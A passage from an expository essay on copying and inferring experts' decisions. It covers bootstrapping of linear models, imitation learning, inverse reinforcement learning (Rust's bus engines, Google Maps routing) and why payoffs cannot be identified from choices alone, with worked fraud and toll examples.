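| Graduate students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
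| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as weights taken from people, and equal weights did better. In 1971, Dawes published a study of 111 students whom the University of Oregon's psychology department had admitted between 1964 and 1967. The department's faculty rated how the students were doing in 1969. The admissions committee's original scores had a correlation of 0.19 with these ratings, while a formula that gave equal weight to test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48.

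The committee's figure is uncertain because Dawes could base it on only 23 of the 111 students. It also leaves out everyone the committee rejected, which makes the committee's skill hard to assess. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same problem in their study of bail decisions. But the pattern across the table doesn't depend on this comparison.

Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing which cues to look at and in which direction they point, but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. Dawes knew of one published study in which bootstrapping did not beat the experts. Loan officers predicted bankruptcies with 74% accuracy, and their models with 72%. When Goldberg later rescaled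 the skewed financial ratios, most of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was 80% accurate.

So a firm that fits a formula to its best analyst's decisions may get good predictions without capturing much that is particular to that analyst.

### Why this is mostly evidence about prediction

All these studies compare judgments with an outcome that researchers could look up, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a bankruptcy. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies that had no such outcome. The payoffs in a decision often can't be looked up, for example the value that a bank puts on a customer's embarrassment.

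Correlation also doesn't measure the threshold at which an expert acts. Suppose two analysts agree on the rating of every payment, but one refuses payments rated above 50 and the other refuses those above 70. They have the same accuracy in the lens model equation, yet they turn away different numbers of honest customers. Critics made a related objection in the 1970s, saying that researchers needed to account for how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set of options, for which a good ranking is enough. A ranking is enough for a university with a fixed number of places, but a bank has no fixed number of payments to refuse.

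Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, makes the stronger claim that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can apply it "blindly" when information about the outcome is missing or vague. This is reasonable when there is a fact that nobody has recorded, but less clearly so for values. A copy may well be closer to what the analyst would decide on a good day. But suppose the analyst always approves payments to hospitals, however suspicious they look. A linear model without a cue for hospitals would treat these approvals as noise. Fraud records can't show whether the approvals were mistakes or reflected what the analyst cares about. If they were mistakes, removing them is an improvement, but otherwise the model has lost some of the judgment it was supposed to copy.

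Bowman's planning rules come closer to judgment, because a manager's choice between overtime and layoffs depends on how bad each one is. But showing that the rules produce better plans than the manager does still requires assigning costs to overtime and layoffs, which the method was meant to avoid.

Dawes describes a case in which researchers separated facts from values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides argued about particular bullets and called on ballistics experts to support them. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The aims were to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and protect bystanders, and the researchers asked the ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim should count, so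 the researchers proposed equal weights. The city council accepted the resulting choice, a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people. The equal weights were a political compromise, and ballistics data could not have shown them to be correct.

### Imitation learning and compounding errors

Imitation learning is the modern form of bootstrapping. In its simplest version, a neural network replaces the regression and learns to predict what an expert did in each situation. The cues can be camera images or text rather than a short list of numbers. A network can also learn nonlinear rules, so it can lose less of the expert's judgment than a linear model does. But it still can't learn from information that nobody recorded. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that when people have such information, there is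 reason to think no learning algorithm can make their expertise unnecessary.

In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) describe how developers of self-driving cars recorded millions of miles of human driving instead of writing a rule for every situation on the road. The developers matched the sensor readings with the driver's steering, braking and accelerating, and the AI then had to predict what a human driver would do. Agrawal et al. add that some judgment tasks will become a series of predictions.

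This can be reconciled with their later assumption that finding out payoffs "is not a prediction problem" if predicting an action doesn't require knowing what it is worth. For example, a network that copies considerate drivers will brake gently without anyone having put a value on comfort, though it will also copy the drivers' bad habits.

Copying a driver is harder than copying a clinician in one way: a driver's steering changes what the driver sees a moment later, while a clinician's rating of one patient has no effect on the next patient's test scores. If the copy steers slightly too far to the left, the car ends up closer to the edge of the lane than human drivers usually let it get, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover. The copy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car into even less familiar situations.

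If a copy has a chance ε of making an error at each decision in familiar situations, and errors have no effect on later decisions, it will make εT errors on average over T decisions. In the worst case, the copy never recovers from its first error and gets every later decision wrong. The average is then roughly εT²/2, as long as εT is small. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and a trip of 1,000 decisions, the copy would average about 50 errors per trip instead of 0.1. A copy can therefore score very well on recorded driving and still be dangerous on the road.

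In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The copy acts, an expert says what they would have done in the resulting situations, and the developers add those answers to the training data. This takes more of the expert's time, which copying was meant to save. In a 2017 article, Agrawal and colleagues describe a similar need at Tesla, which wanted its cars to drive themselves partly to see when human drivers chose to intervene. They add that a car may need many millions of miles to learn about the rare incidents that tend to cause accidents.

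Card payments depend on each other less than steering movements do. But as fraudsters adapt to a model that copies a bank analyst's decisions, the analyst's past decisions will become a poorer guide to detecting fraud.

### Models trained on many people's choices

Some researchers train models on the choices of thousands of people rather than on one expert's records. For *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues collected more than 240,000 choices on over 13,000 problems about gambles. Standard machine learning methods had predicted such choices badly from small data sets because human behavior is so variable. The researchers first trained a neural network on artificial choices generated by a psychological theory, then trained it further on real ones. This made the predictions more accurate, even with the larger data set.

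Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. They built it by further training a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all the experiments, it predicted new participants' choices better than established psychological models did. Jeffrey Bowers and other critics replied that accurate predictions don't show that the model reaches its answers the way people do.

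These models also learn to predict people's mistakes, which is a bigger problem for a firm that wants to automate decisions. The psychological theory that Bourgin and colleagues used includes tendencies to assume the worst outcome and to treat all outcomes as equally likely. Fitting a model to many choices averages out random errors, but it preserves a bias that most people share. It can also combine the judgments of people who disagree. If half the analysts refuse payments with more than a 10% chance of fraud and half refuse only those with more than a 30% chance, a model may correctly predict that a payment at 20% has an even chance of refusal, but the bank still has to decide whether to refuse it.

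General-purpose language models are trained on a lot of text about how professionals decide, but they may not decide the same way. *Judge AI* (2026) reports attempts to bring the decisions of GPT, OpenAI's language model, closer to those of human judges. In one, the researchers asked GPT how many of 25 federal judges would uphold a lower court's decision. The gap between the share of decisions GPT upheld and the share real judges upheld grew slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23. GPT answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, so the details of the case hardly affected its answer. The paper suggests that GPT may have relied on the fact that appeal courts uphold most decisions. The researchers changed only the prompt, so training on actual rulings might work better.

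*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) instead trains small language models to follow a decision procedure. The researchers first ask a model how likely an outcome is, then keep the evidence fixed and change only the costs of the two possible mistakes and the wording. The same kind of threshold as in the fraud example determines the right action, so they can check whether the model applied the costs correctly. If this training works, a bank can change a cost by giving the model the new figure, which it can't do with a model that copies its analyst's decisions.

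## Inferring payoffs from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the payoffs behind someone's decisions, which a copy of the decisions doesn't include. It takes a record of the situations people faced and the actions they took, and produces a reward function that would explain those actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behavior from it. A survey by Arora and Doshi (2018) describes IRL as a way to avoid specifying a reward function by hand.

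Inferring payoffs is more useful than copying behavior when the situation changes, because the payoffs still apply. If a bridge closes, a record of a commuter's turns is of little use, but someone who knows how the commuter weighs time against tolls can work out which route the commuter would now want.

### The price of a minute

Suppose drivers can take a toll road, which needs 20 minutes and costs $3, or a free road. When the free road takes 26 minutes, 73% of drivers pay the toll. When it takes 30 minutes, 95% do. A standard assumption is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(utility), where utility is what the option is worth to the driver. Each extra unit of utility then multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 2.7. Let a minute cost the driver a units of utility and a dollar of toll cost b:

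utility = −a × minutes − b × toll

With two options, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in utility. Odds of 73 to 27 have a logarithm of about 1, and odds of 95 to 5 have a logarithm of about 3. The toll road saves 6 minutes in one case and 10 in the other, so

6a − 3b = 1
10a − 3b = 3

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 4a = 2, so a minute is worth 0.5 and a dollar of toll about 0.67. We can therefore infer, without asking drivers, that they will pay about 75 cents to save a minute.

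We can also use these numbers to predict choices in cases that are not in the records. If the free road's travel time drops to 22 minutes, the toll road saves 2 minutes, worth 1 unit, and costs $3, worth 2 units. The log odds of paying are 1 − 2 = −1, so about 27% of drivers should pay. If the toll instead doubles to $6 while the free road takes 26 minutes, the log odds are 3 − 4 = −1, and the forecast is again about 27%.

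The forecast for the higher toll is less reliable. Every toll in the records was $3, so the data show only that drivers dislike the toll road as much as they dislike 4 extra minutes of travel. Some of that could be dislike of stopping at a booth, which would not double with the price. The 0.67 per dollar depends on the modeler's assumption that the whole effect comes from the price and grows in proportion to it.

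For a single choice like this, the calculation is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. IRL goes beyond logistic regression when one choice affects the next.

### Decisions in sequence

Some decisions affect the choices a person faces later. A driver who joins a highway can't leave until the next exit, and a manager who postpones a repair has an older machine next month. Researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward for each state. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.) A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy has the highest total reward over time, often with later rewards discounted, so a good action may have a poor immediate reward.

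Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions would make an expert's policy the best one. Write V(s) for the total reward that the expert can expect from state s onward. If rewards depend only on the state, the expert's action a* in state s has to satisfy

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every other action a, where the sums run over the possible next states s′. In words, the expert's action must lead to states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those that any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from the usual definition of an optimal policy. The reward for the current state drops out because it is the same whatever the expert does next.

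Many reward functions make the expert's policy optimal, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward function that separates the expert's policy as far as possible from worse policies. Linear programming can find such a function efficiently.

### Matching an expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004) could both drive, but neither believed he could write down a reward function for driving well. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they assumed that the right function was a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car, with unknown weights.

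Under this assumption, a policy's total reward depends only on how much of each feature it collects. Suppose a commuter's trips average 20 minutes and two left turns. A program whose trips have the same averages is exactly as good by the commuter's standards, whether the commuter hates left turns or doesn't notice them. The program can therefore match the expert's performance by matching the expert's feature totals, without knowing the weights.

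The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps:

1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stops when the margin falls below a small number ε. Some mixture of the policies in the collection then has almost the same totals as the expert, and its total reward is within ε of the expert's for any weights of the allowed size. They proved that the algorithm always stops after a limited number of rounds. In tests on a 128-by-128 grid, it needed far fewer demonstrations than direct copying to come close to the expert.

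They also tested the algorithm in a highway simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad, and the algorithm reproduced all five recognizably. The table shows how much of the time the car was colliding and the weight the algorithm put on collisions.

| Driving style | Collisions, human | Collisions, program | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
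| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The weights mostly make sense. The middle-lane driver's steering looks like that of someone who didn't mind crashing, and the near-zero weight on crashing is consistent with that. The weight is slightly positive, but this doesn't show that the driver enjoyed crashing a little, because Abbeel and Ng guarantee the program's performance, not the weights. They also chose the final policy for each style by looking at the candidates, so some human judgment remained.

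The method infers the demonstrated aims without evaluating whether they are good. If a bank applied it to an analyst who liked to refuse foreigners, the resulting reward function would assign a positive value to refusing foreigners. That preference may at least be easier to notice in a list of weights than in a copied policy.

### Maximum entropy

People don't drive perfectly consistently, and many different mixtures of routes can have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them with a principle from statistics. They take the probability distribution that matches the observed totals but is otherwise as noncommittal as possible, which in technical terms has the highest entropy. It turns out to have the same form as the formula for the toll road, with whole routes as the options:

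P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here f lists the route's features, such as minutes and tolls, θ lists their weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

The best weights are those that make the recorded routes most probable. A program can find them by starting anywhere and repeatedly applying

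θ ← θ + η × (observed average of f − average of f that the model predicts)

where η is a small step size. If drivers spend less time on the road than the model predicts, the update makes minutes more costly. The updates stop when the two averages agree, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition.

In the toll example, suppose both weights start at zero, so the model predicts that half the drivers will pay in each situation. Its predicted totals across the two situations are 48 minutes and $3 in tolls, while the drivers averaged 42.12 minutes and $5.04. With η = 0.05, the first update moves the weight on a minute to −0.29 and the weight on a dollar to +0.10. The weight on a dollar is temporarily positive, as if tolls were attractive, because drivers paid more in tolls than the model predicted. But the model now predicts that 89% and 96% of drivers will pay, which is too many, so the next update lowers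 that weight. After many more updates, the weights settle near −0.5 for a minute and −0.67 for a dollar.

A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backward from the destination, calculating for each road segment the combined weight of all the ways to continue. This gives the probability of each turn. The algorithm then works forward from the start to calculate how often drivers are expected to use each segment. These frequencies are enough to predict the averages.

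Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. For 53% of the test trips, the predicted route shared at least 90% of its distance with the one the driver took. Predicting the fastest route achieved 43%, and an earlier maximum-margin IRL method achieved 47%.

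Another approach applies the exponential formula at each turn instead of to whole routes. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir used it in a Bayesian version of IRL, which produces a probability for each possible reward function rather than one best answer. Ziebart and colleagues object that it makes a route's probability depend on where the roads fork. If three equally good routes lead to the same place and two of them share their first stretch, the turn-by-turn model gives those two 25% each and the other 50%, while the maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

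Neither answer is always right. If the two routes that share a first stretch differ only by a side street, most drivers probably think of them as one route, so a 50% probability for the other route seems more sensible. In the Pittsburgh data, at least, the whole-route model predicted better, with 53% against about 51%.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists had been solving the same problem for years under the name of structural estimation. The best-known example, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), studies the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he had to decide for each bus whether to keep repairing the engine or replace it with a new or rebuilt one. Replacing it too early wasted money, but waiting too long risked a breakdown with passengers on board.

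Rust had records of mileage and repairs from 1974 to 1985, and estimated the model on 104 buses. He knew what an engine cost, but the company's books didn't show what Zurcher thought a breakdown cost in lost goodwill. So Rust inferred it, together with the cost of maintenance, from the replacements. In his model, keeping an engine with mileage x costs c(x) this month, and replacing it costs RC plus c(0). The value of each choice, v, is minus this cost plus the discounted value of the months that follow. The probability of replacement is

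P(replace | x) = exp(v of replacing) / [exp(v of replacing) + exp(v of keeping)]

The estimation has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop calculates the future value of each choice for a given guess at the costs. The outer loop then adjusts the guess to make Zurcher's actual decisions more probable. Each guess took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

The results explained why Zurcher replaced engines on the company's newer buses 57,600 miles sooner on average than on its 1975 model, even though the newer buses' replacement engines cost about 25% more. Rust estimated that Zurcher saw monthly costs rising by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, compared with $1.70 on the 1975 buses. A newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would therefore cost $225 a month more to run than one with a new engine.

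Costs can be inferred from choices only relative to one another, so Rust used the known price of a replacement, $9,499 for the newer buses, to convert the estimates to dollars.

Rust also needed Zurcher's help with the shape of the cost curve. Statistical tests could not reject any of the curves he tried, although some implied very different behavior at high mileages, where there were few data. Rust showed Zurcher what each curve implied about his chance of replacing an engine, and Zurcher picked the ones in which that chance levels off at 7% or 8% a month after 350,000 miles. This was sensible, but it means that part of the judgment came from asking the expert rather than from data on his decisions.

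Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected discrepancies in how researchers had prepared the data, then repeated the estimation. The estimates changed modestly, and Rust's evidence that Zurcher considered future as well as current costs held up.

Rust used the estimated payoffs to predict what Zurcher would do if engines became much cheaper or more expensive. Past records could not show this directly because the price had barely changed. The prediction depends on the model. At the actual price, a model in which Zurcher ignores the future predicts the same number of replacements as one in which he plans ahead, but it predicts more at low prices and fewer at high ones. Two reward functions can match the old behavior equally well and still lead to different choices in a new situation, which is where IRL is supposed to be better than copying.

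### How the two methods correspond

Rust described his paper as solving the "inverse" of the usual engineering problem, which starts from known costs and calculates the best time to replace a machine. The parallels with maximum entropy IRL are close:

| | Ziebart and colleagues | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| State | Road segment | Mileage on the engine |
| Action | Next turn | Keep or replace |
| Unknown payoffs | Costs of turns and types of road | Costs of running and replacing an engine |
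| Choice formula | exp(reward), scaled to add up to 1 | exp(value), scaled to add up to 1 |
| Fitting | Make the observed routes most probable | Make the observed decisions most probable |

In both, the methods are slow because a program must solve the whole decision problem again for each new guess at the payoffs.

Ziebart and colleagues and Rust differ in how they explain why people don't always take the option that looks best. Ziebart and colleagues call drivers' behavior noisy and imperfect. Rust objects to adding an error to the decision, because this assumes that a person calculates the best action and then randomly does something else. In Rust's model, Zurcher always chooses the best action, but he knows things that are missing from the data, such as a driver's report that a bus is running smoothly or the lack of a free bay in the workshop. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility*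 (2021) applies this idea to drivers' routes and shows that maximum entropy IRL is a special case.

Even if both explanations lead to the same formula, a firm should care which one is true. If the 27% of drivers who avoid the toll road in the example are making a mistake, a navigation app should send everyone down the toll road. If they avoid it because they are in no hurry, the app should ask drivers whether they are in a hurry.

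Both explanations assume that people are trying, more or less successfully, to maximize a consistent payoff. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, note that this assumption is common in econometrics and the design of interactive systems, but that decades of psychological experiments have shown it to be false. It may still be a useful approximation for someone like Zurcher, who had more than 20 years of practice.

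The assumption also makes the method unsuitable for judging whether an expert's decisions are good. If Zurcher replaced engines too early because he overestimated the cost of breakdowns, Rust's method would overestimate that cost too, and his timing would look about right. To find such mistakes, a firm needs evidence about payoffs that doesn't come from the expert's decisions. In *Strategic timing of investment over the business cycle*, McClelland and Rust (2016) used an equipment rental company's data on revenues, maintenance costs and resale prices to calculate when it should replace its machines. They did not assume that the managers' timing was already right, so they could estimate the gains from improving it. They found that better timing could raise profits by between 1% and more than 1,700%.

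### Google Maps

The largest published use of IRL is in route recommendations. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) trained a system on 110 million trips over a road network with 200 million states. The reward function had 360 million parameters, and the final training run took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

Google's existing method was a case of reward function engineering. It started from the predicted travel time and added hand-tuned penalties for things drivers dislike, such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the one the driver took rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% with the learned rewards, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the improvement was 24.1% where data were available.

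Learning rewards instead of copying turns also had practical benefits. The best turn at an intersection depends on the destination, so a copied policy would have to run again at every step of every request. But the reward for a stretch of road can be the same wherever the driver is going, so Google can calculate it once, store it and use ordinary route-finding software to choose each route. Google could also add a penalty for driving past schools without collecting data on new trips.

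The main obstacle was solving the decision problem for the whole world at each training step. Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* explains that the map can't be split into pieces smaller than a metropolitan area, because the program has to consider all reasonable routes between a trip's start and end. Barnes and colleagues trained a separate model for each region and merged road segments that offered no choice of turn. To simplify the planning, their algorithm weighs all the options for the first ten decisions, as maximum entropy IRL does, then assumes that the driver takes the best route from there. It trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.

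The new algorithm accounts for little of the gain in accuracy, however. For driving, it was only 0.4% better than the next-best IRL method, and the paper's threshold for statistical significance was a p-value of 0.122, looser than the customary 0.05. What the reward function could represent mattered much more. The researchers compared several versions in nine metropolitan areas:

| Reward function | Exact matches, driving |
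|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% |
| Separate value for every link in the network | 49.3% |
| Neural network and separate values | 50.3% |

Most of the improvement came from giving every link its own reward. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system learned a large positive reward for it. That reward corrects an error in the map rather than reflecting a preference for gated roads. In the terms of Agrawal and colleagues, the learned number combines prediction with judgment, and trip data alone isn't enough to separate them.

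Values for individual links also weaken the main argument for IRL, because a value learned for one link doesn't apply to any other, whereas a weight on unpaved roads also applies to new unpaved roads. The researchers found that the regional models were less accurate outside their own regions. They interpret this as evidence of local preferences, though local errors in the map could have contributed.

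An exact match with the driver's route is also an imperfect measure of quality. The researchers removed noisy and poor routes but acknowledge that the system will still learn some rewards that don't reflect what travelers want. All the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and many of them were presumably following Google's directions. If so, some of the preferences the system learned were ones Google had already built into its recommendations.

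## What decisions alone cannot reveal about payoffs

Any method that infers payoffs from choices can run into the problem seen with the Nottingham road, where the learned reward corrected an error in the map. People choose according to what they believe as well as what they want, and they sometimes make mistakes, so a record of their choices mixes all three.

### Three explanations for one cutoff

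Suppose a bank's records show that a fraud analyst starts refusing payments once their actual fraud rate reaches 10%. If the analyst estimates the risk correctly, the threshold formula implies that a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a false alarm. But the analyst may believe that 30% of these payments are fraudulent, and a cutoff at 30% implies a ratio of only 7 to 3. Or the analyst may estimate the risk correctly and consider a missed fraud four times as bad, which would justify a cutoff of 20%. The records could still show a cutoff of 10% if the software preselects "refuse" above that level and the analyst rarely changes it.

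| Explanation | Missed fraud compared with false alarm | Best cutoff for a machine with accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Overestimated risk | 7 to 3 | 30% |
| Accurate beliefs, but a habit of accepting the default | 4 to 1 | 20% |

The bank needs to know which explanation is right before it gives the payoffs to a machine that predicts better than the analyst. Suppose a false alarm costs $30 and a missed fraud costs $70. A machine with a 10% cutoff would refuse a payment with a 20% chance of fraud, at an average cost of 0.8 × $30 = $24, when approving it would cost 0.2 × $70 = $14. But if the costs are $10 and $90, refusing the payment costs $8 on average and approving it costs $18, so a bank that raised the cutoff to 30% would approve such payments and lose an extra $10 on each, on average.

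More records of the same kind don't help. Suppose the analyst believes that the odds of fraud are k times what they really are. The analyst then refuses a payment when

k × real odds > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fraud

In the records, the real odds at the cutoff are 1 to 9. This fits both k = 1 with costs of 1 and 9 and k = 27/7 (about 3.9) with costs of 3 and 7. For any cost ratio, some value of k produces the same decisions.

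### Many rewards for the same behavior

Payoffs can remain uncertain even when people have accurate beliefs and choose well. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a large family of reward functions that all lead to the same best policies. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

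Here γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one period from now relative to a reward today. This is the potential-based shaping that DeepMind recommends for adding helpful rewards safely. Over a long series of moves, the additions cancel, apart from −Φ of the starting state, which no choice of action can change. So when someone tries to work out R from behavior, the behavior fits R′ just as well.

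Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, find every reward function that fits a given pattern of choices, assuming that people choose according to the exponential formula. They show that for any values v(s) that one cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed choice probabilities π(a|s):

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

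T gives the probability of each next state, and λ measures how random the choices are. Suppose a maintenance manager chooses whether to keep or replace an engine at each of 100 mileages. The reward function contains 200 numbers, one for each action at each mileage, but the records supply only 100, because the chance of keeping an engine is one minus the chance of replacing it. The other 100 can be anything. The manager's choice depends on the immediate payoff plus the value of the future, and the records don't show how to divide the total between the two. Rust avoids this in his model of Harold Zurcher by assuming that an engine costs the same to replace at any mileage and that running costs follow a simple curve.

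Cao and colleagues also prove that we can determine the rewards, up to a constant that affects no decision, by observing two people who have the same rewards but different discount factors, or whose actions have sufficiently different effects. Suppose a service costs a manager c today and saves b next month, so that the log odds of choosing it are γb − c. If a manager with γ = 0.9 chooses the service 73% of the time, then 0.9b − c = 1, which many pairs of b and c satisfy. If a less patient manager with γ = 0.5 chooses it 5% of the time, then 0.5b − c = −3. Together the equations give b = 10 and c = 8.

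*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test, based on the rank of a matrix, for whether two experts are enough. In practice, it may be hard to find two managers who want the same things and differ only in patience, by a known amount. Cao and colleagues add that if the two situations are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

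### When the assumed model of people is wrong

All of this assumes that we know how people turn payoffs into choices. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when that assumption is wrong. A program that assumes people always take the best action is not robust to any departure from that behavior. With the exponential formula, the inferred rewards will still lead to the right policies if a person takes every action occasionally and the best one most often.

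That covers an analyst who is often distracted, but not one who overestimates fraud. With costs of $30 and $70, it is best to approve a payment at 20% risk, but this analyst nearly always refuses such payments. The program would infer that the analyst wants to refuse them.

The program also has to assume a discount factor, and a nearly correct one does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate expected in their first paper that it would, but they prove otherwise in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, the error in the rewards can be around 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true of small errors in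 the assumed effects of actions, but a wrong assumption about how random people's choices are does no harm.

Shaping explains the problem with the discount factor, because the additions to the reward cancel only if γ is right. If Φ gives a state 1,000 points and γ is off by 0.01, 10 points are left over, which can outweigh real payoffs of one or two points.

These theorems describe the worst case among all possible reward functions. In the example of the two managers, assuming that the patient one has γ = 0.91 instead of 0.9 only changes b from 10 to 9.8 and c from 8 to 7.9, because the model has just two unknowns. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid some of the problem, as long as the true one is still included. A modeler who allows only for minutes and tolls gets stable estimates, but they will be wrong if drivers also care about the view.

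### Why the simplest explanation may be absurd

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) does not assume that people are even roughly rational. It describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which covers all the reasoning and biases that turn rewards into behavior. Any reward function can explain any behavior, given a suitable planner.

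Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Some absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do.
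- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and always chooses the worst action.

Each of these needs a program that describes the behavior, plus a few extra lines. A sensible explanation can't be much shorter, because it also has to produce the behavior. The paper argues that it will usually be longer, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. The paper doesn't prove this last claim, and the whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language.

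Preferring the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. An analyst who wants to stop fraud and is good at it makes the same decisions as one who wants fraud to succeed but always picks the worst action for that goal. The second description is only a couple of minus signs longer. Watching the analyst in more situations doesn't help either, because for either reward function, some planner would produce the same behavior in those situations too.

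The paper's appendix has a less extreme example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only one possible hand can beat. Bob is betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. She would call in either case, so we can't tell from the call which is right. Knowing how she reached her decision would help us tell, but only if we could interpret her thoughts correctly.

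Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior. Some are easy to make. For example, any bank will assume that its analyst is trying to stop fraud, rather than trying to help the fraudsters and failing. Others are contentious. They cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Colleagues may similarly disagree about the analyst who always approves payments to hospitals.

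### Good decisions from wrong beliefs

Good results don't show that someone's beliefs are accurate. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes experiments with two bingo cages that held different mixtures of balls. A researcher secretly chose one cage, using known odds, and drew some balls from it. Participants then said which cage the balls came from or, in some experiments, how likely each cage was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the correct answer.

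Only a minority of participants had beliefs that followed Bayes' rule. Some gave too much weight to the balls and others to the initial odds. Yet on average their chance of choosing the right cage was 96% of what a perfect user of Bayes' rule would achieve. They usually went wrong in close cases, where a wrong choice matters least.

It also helped that both mistakes were equally bad, so participants only had to know which cage was more likely. Someone who believes the chance of cage A is 60% when it is really 90% still picks A. If the payoffs changed so that picking A was worthwhile only above 75%, the same person would wrongly reject it. Mu and colleagues prove that only correct beliefs, applied without random errors, lead to the best decision for every possible set of payoffs. An analyst with an excellent record could therefore start deciding badly when the cost of a missed fraud changes,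 and the bank could not have foreseen this from the record.

### Judges and bail

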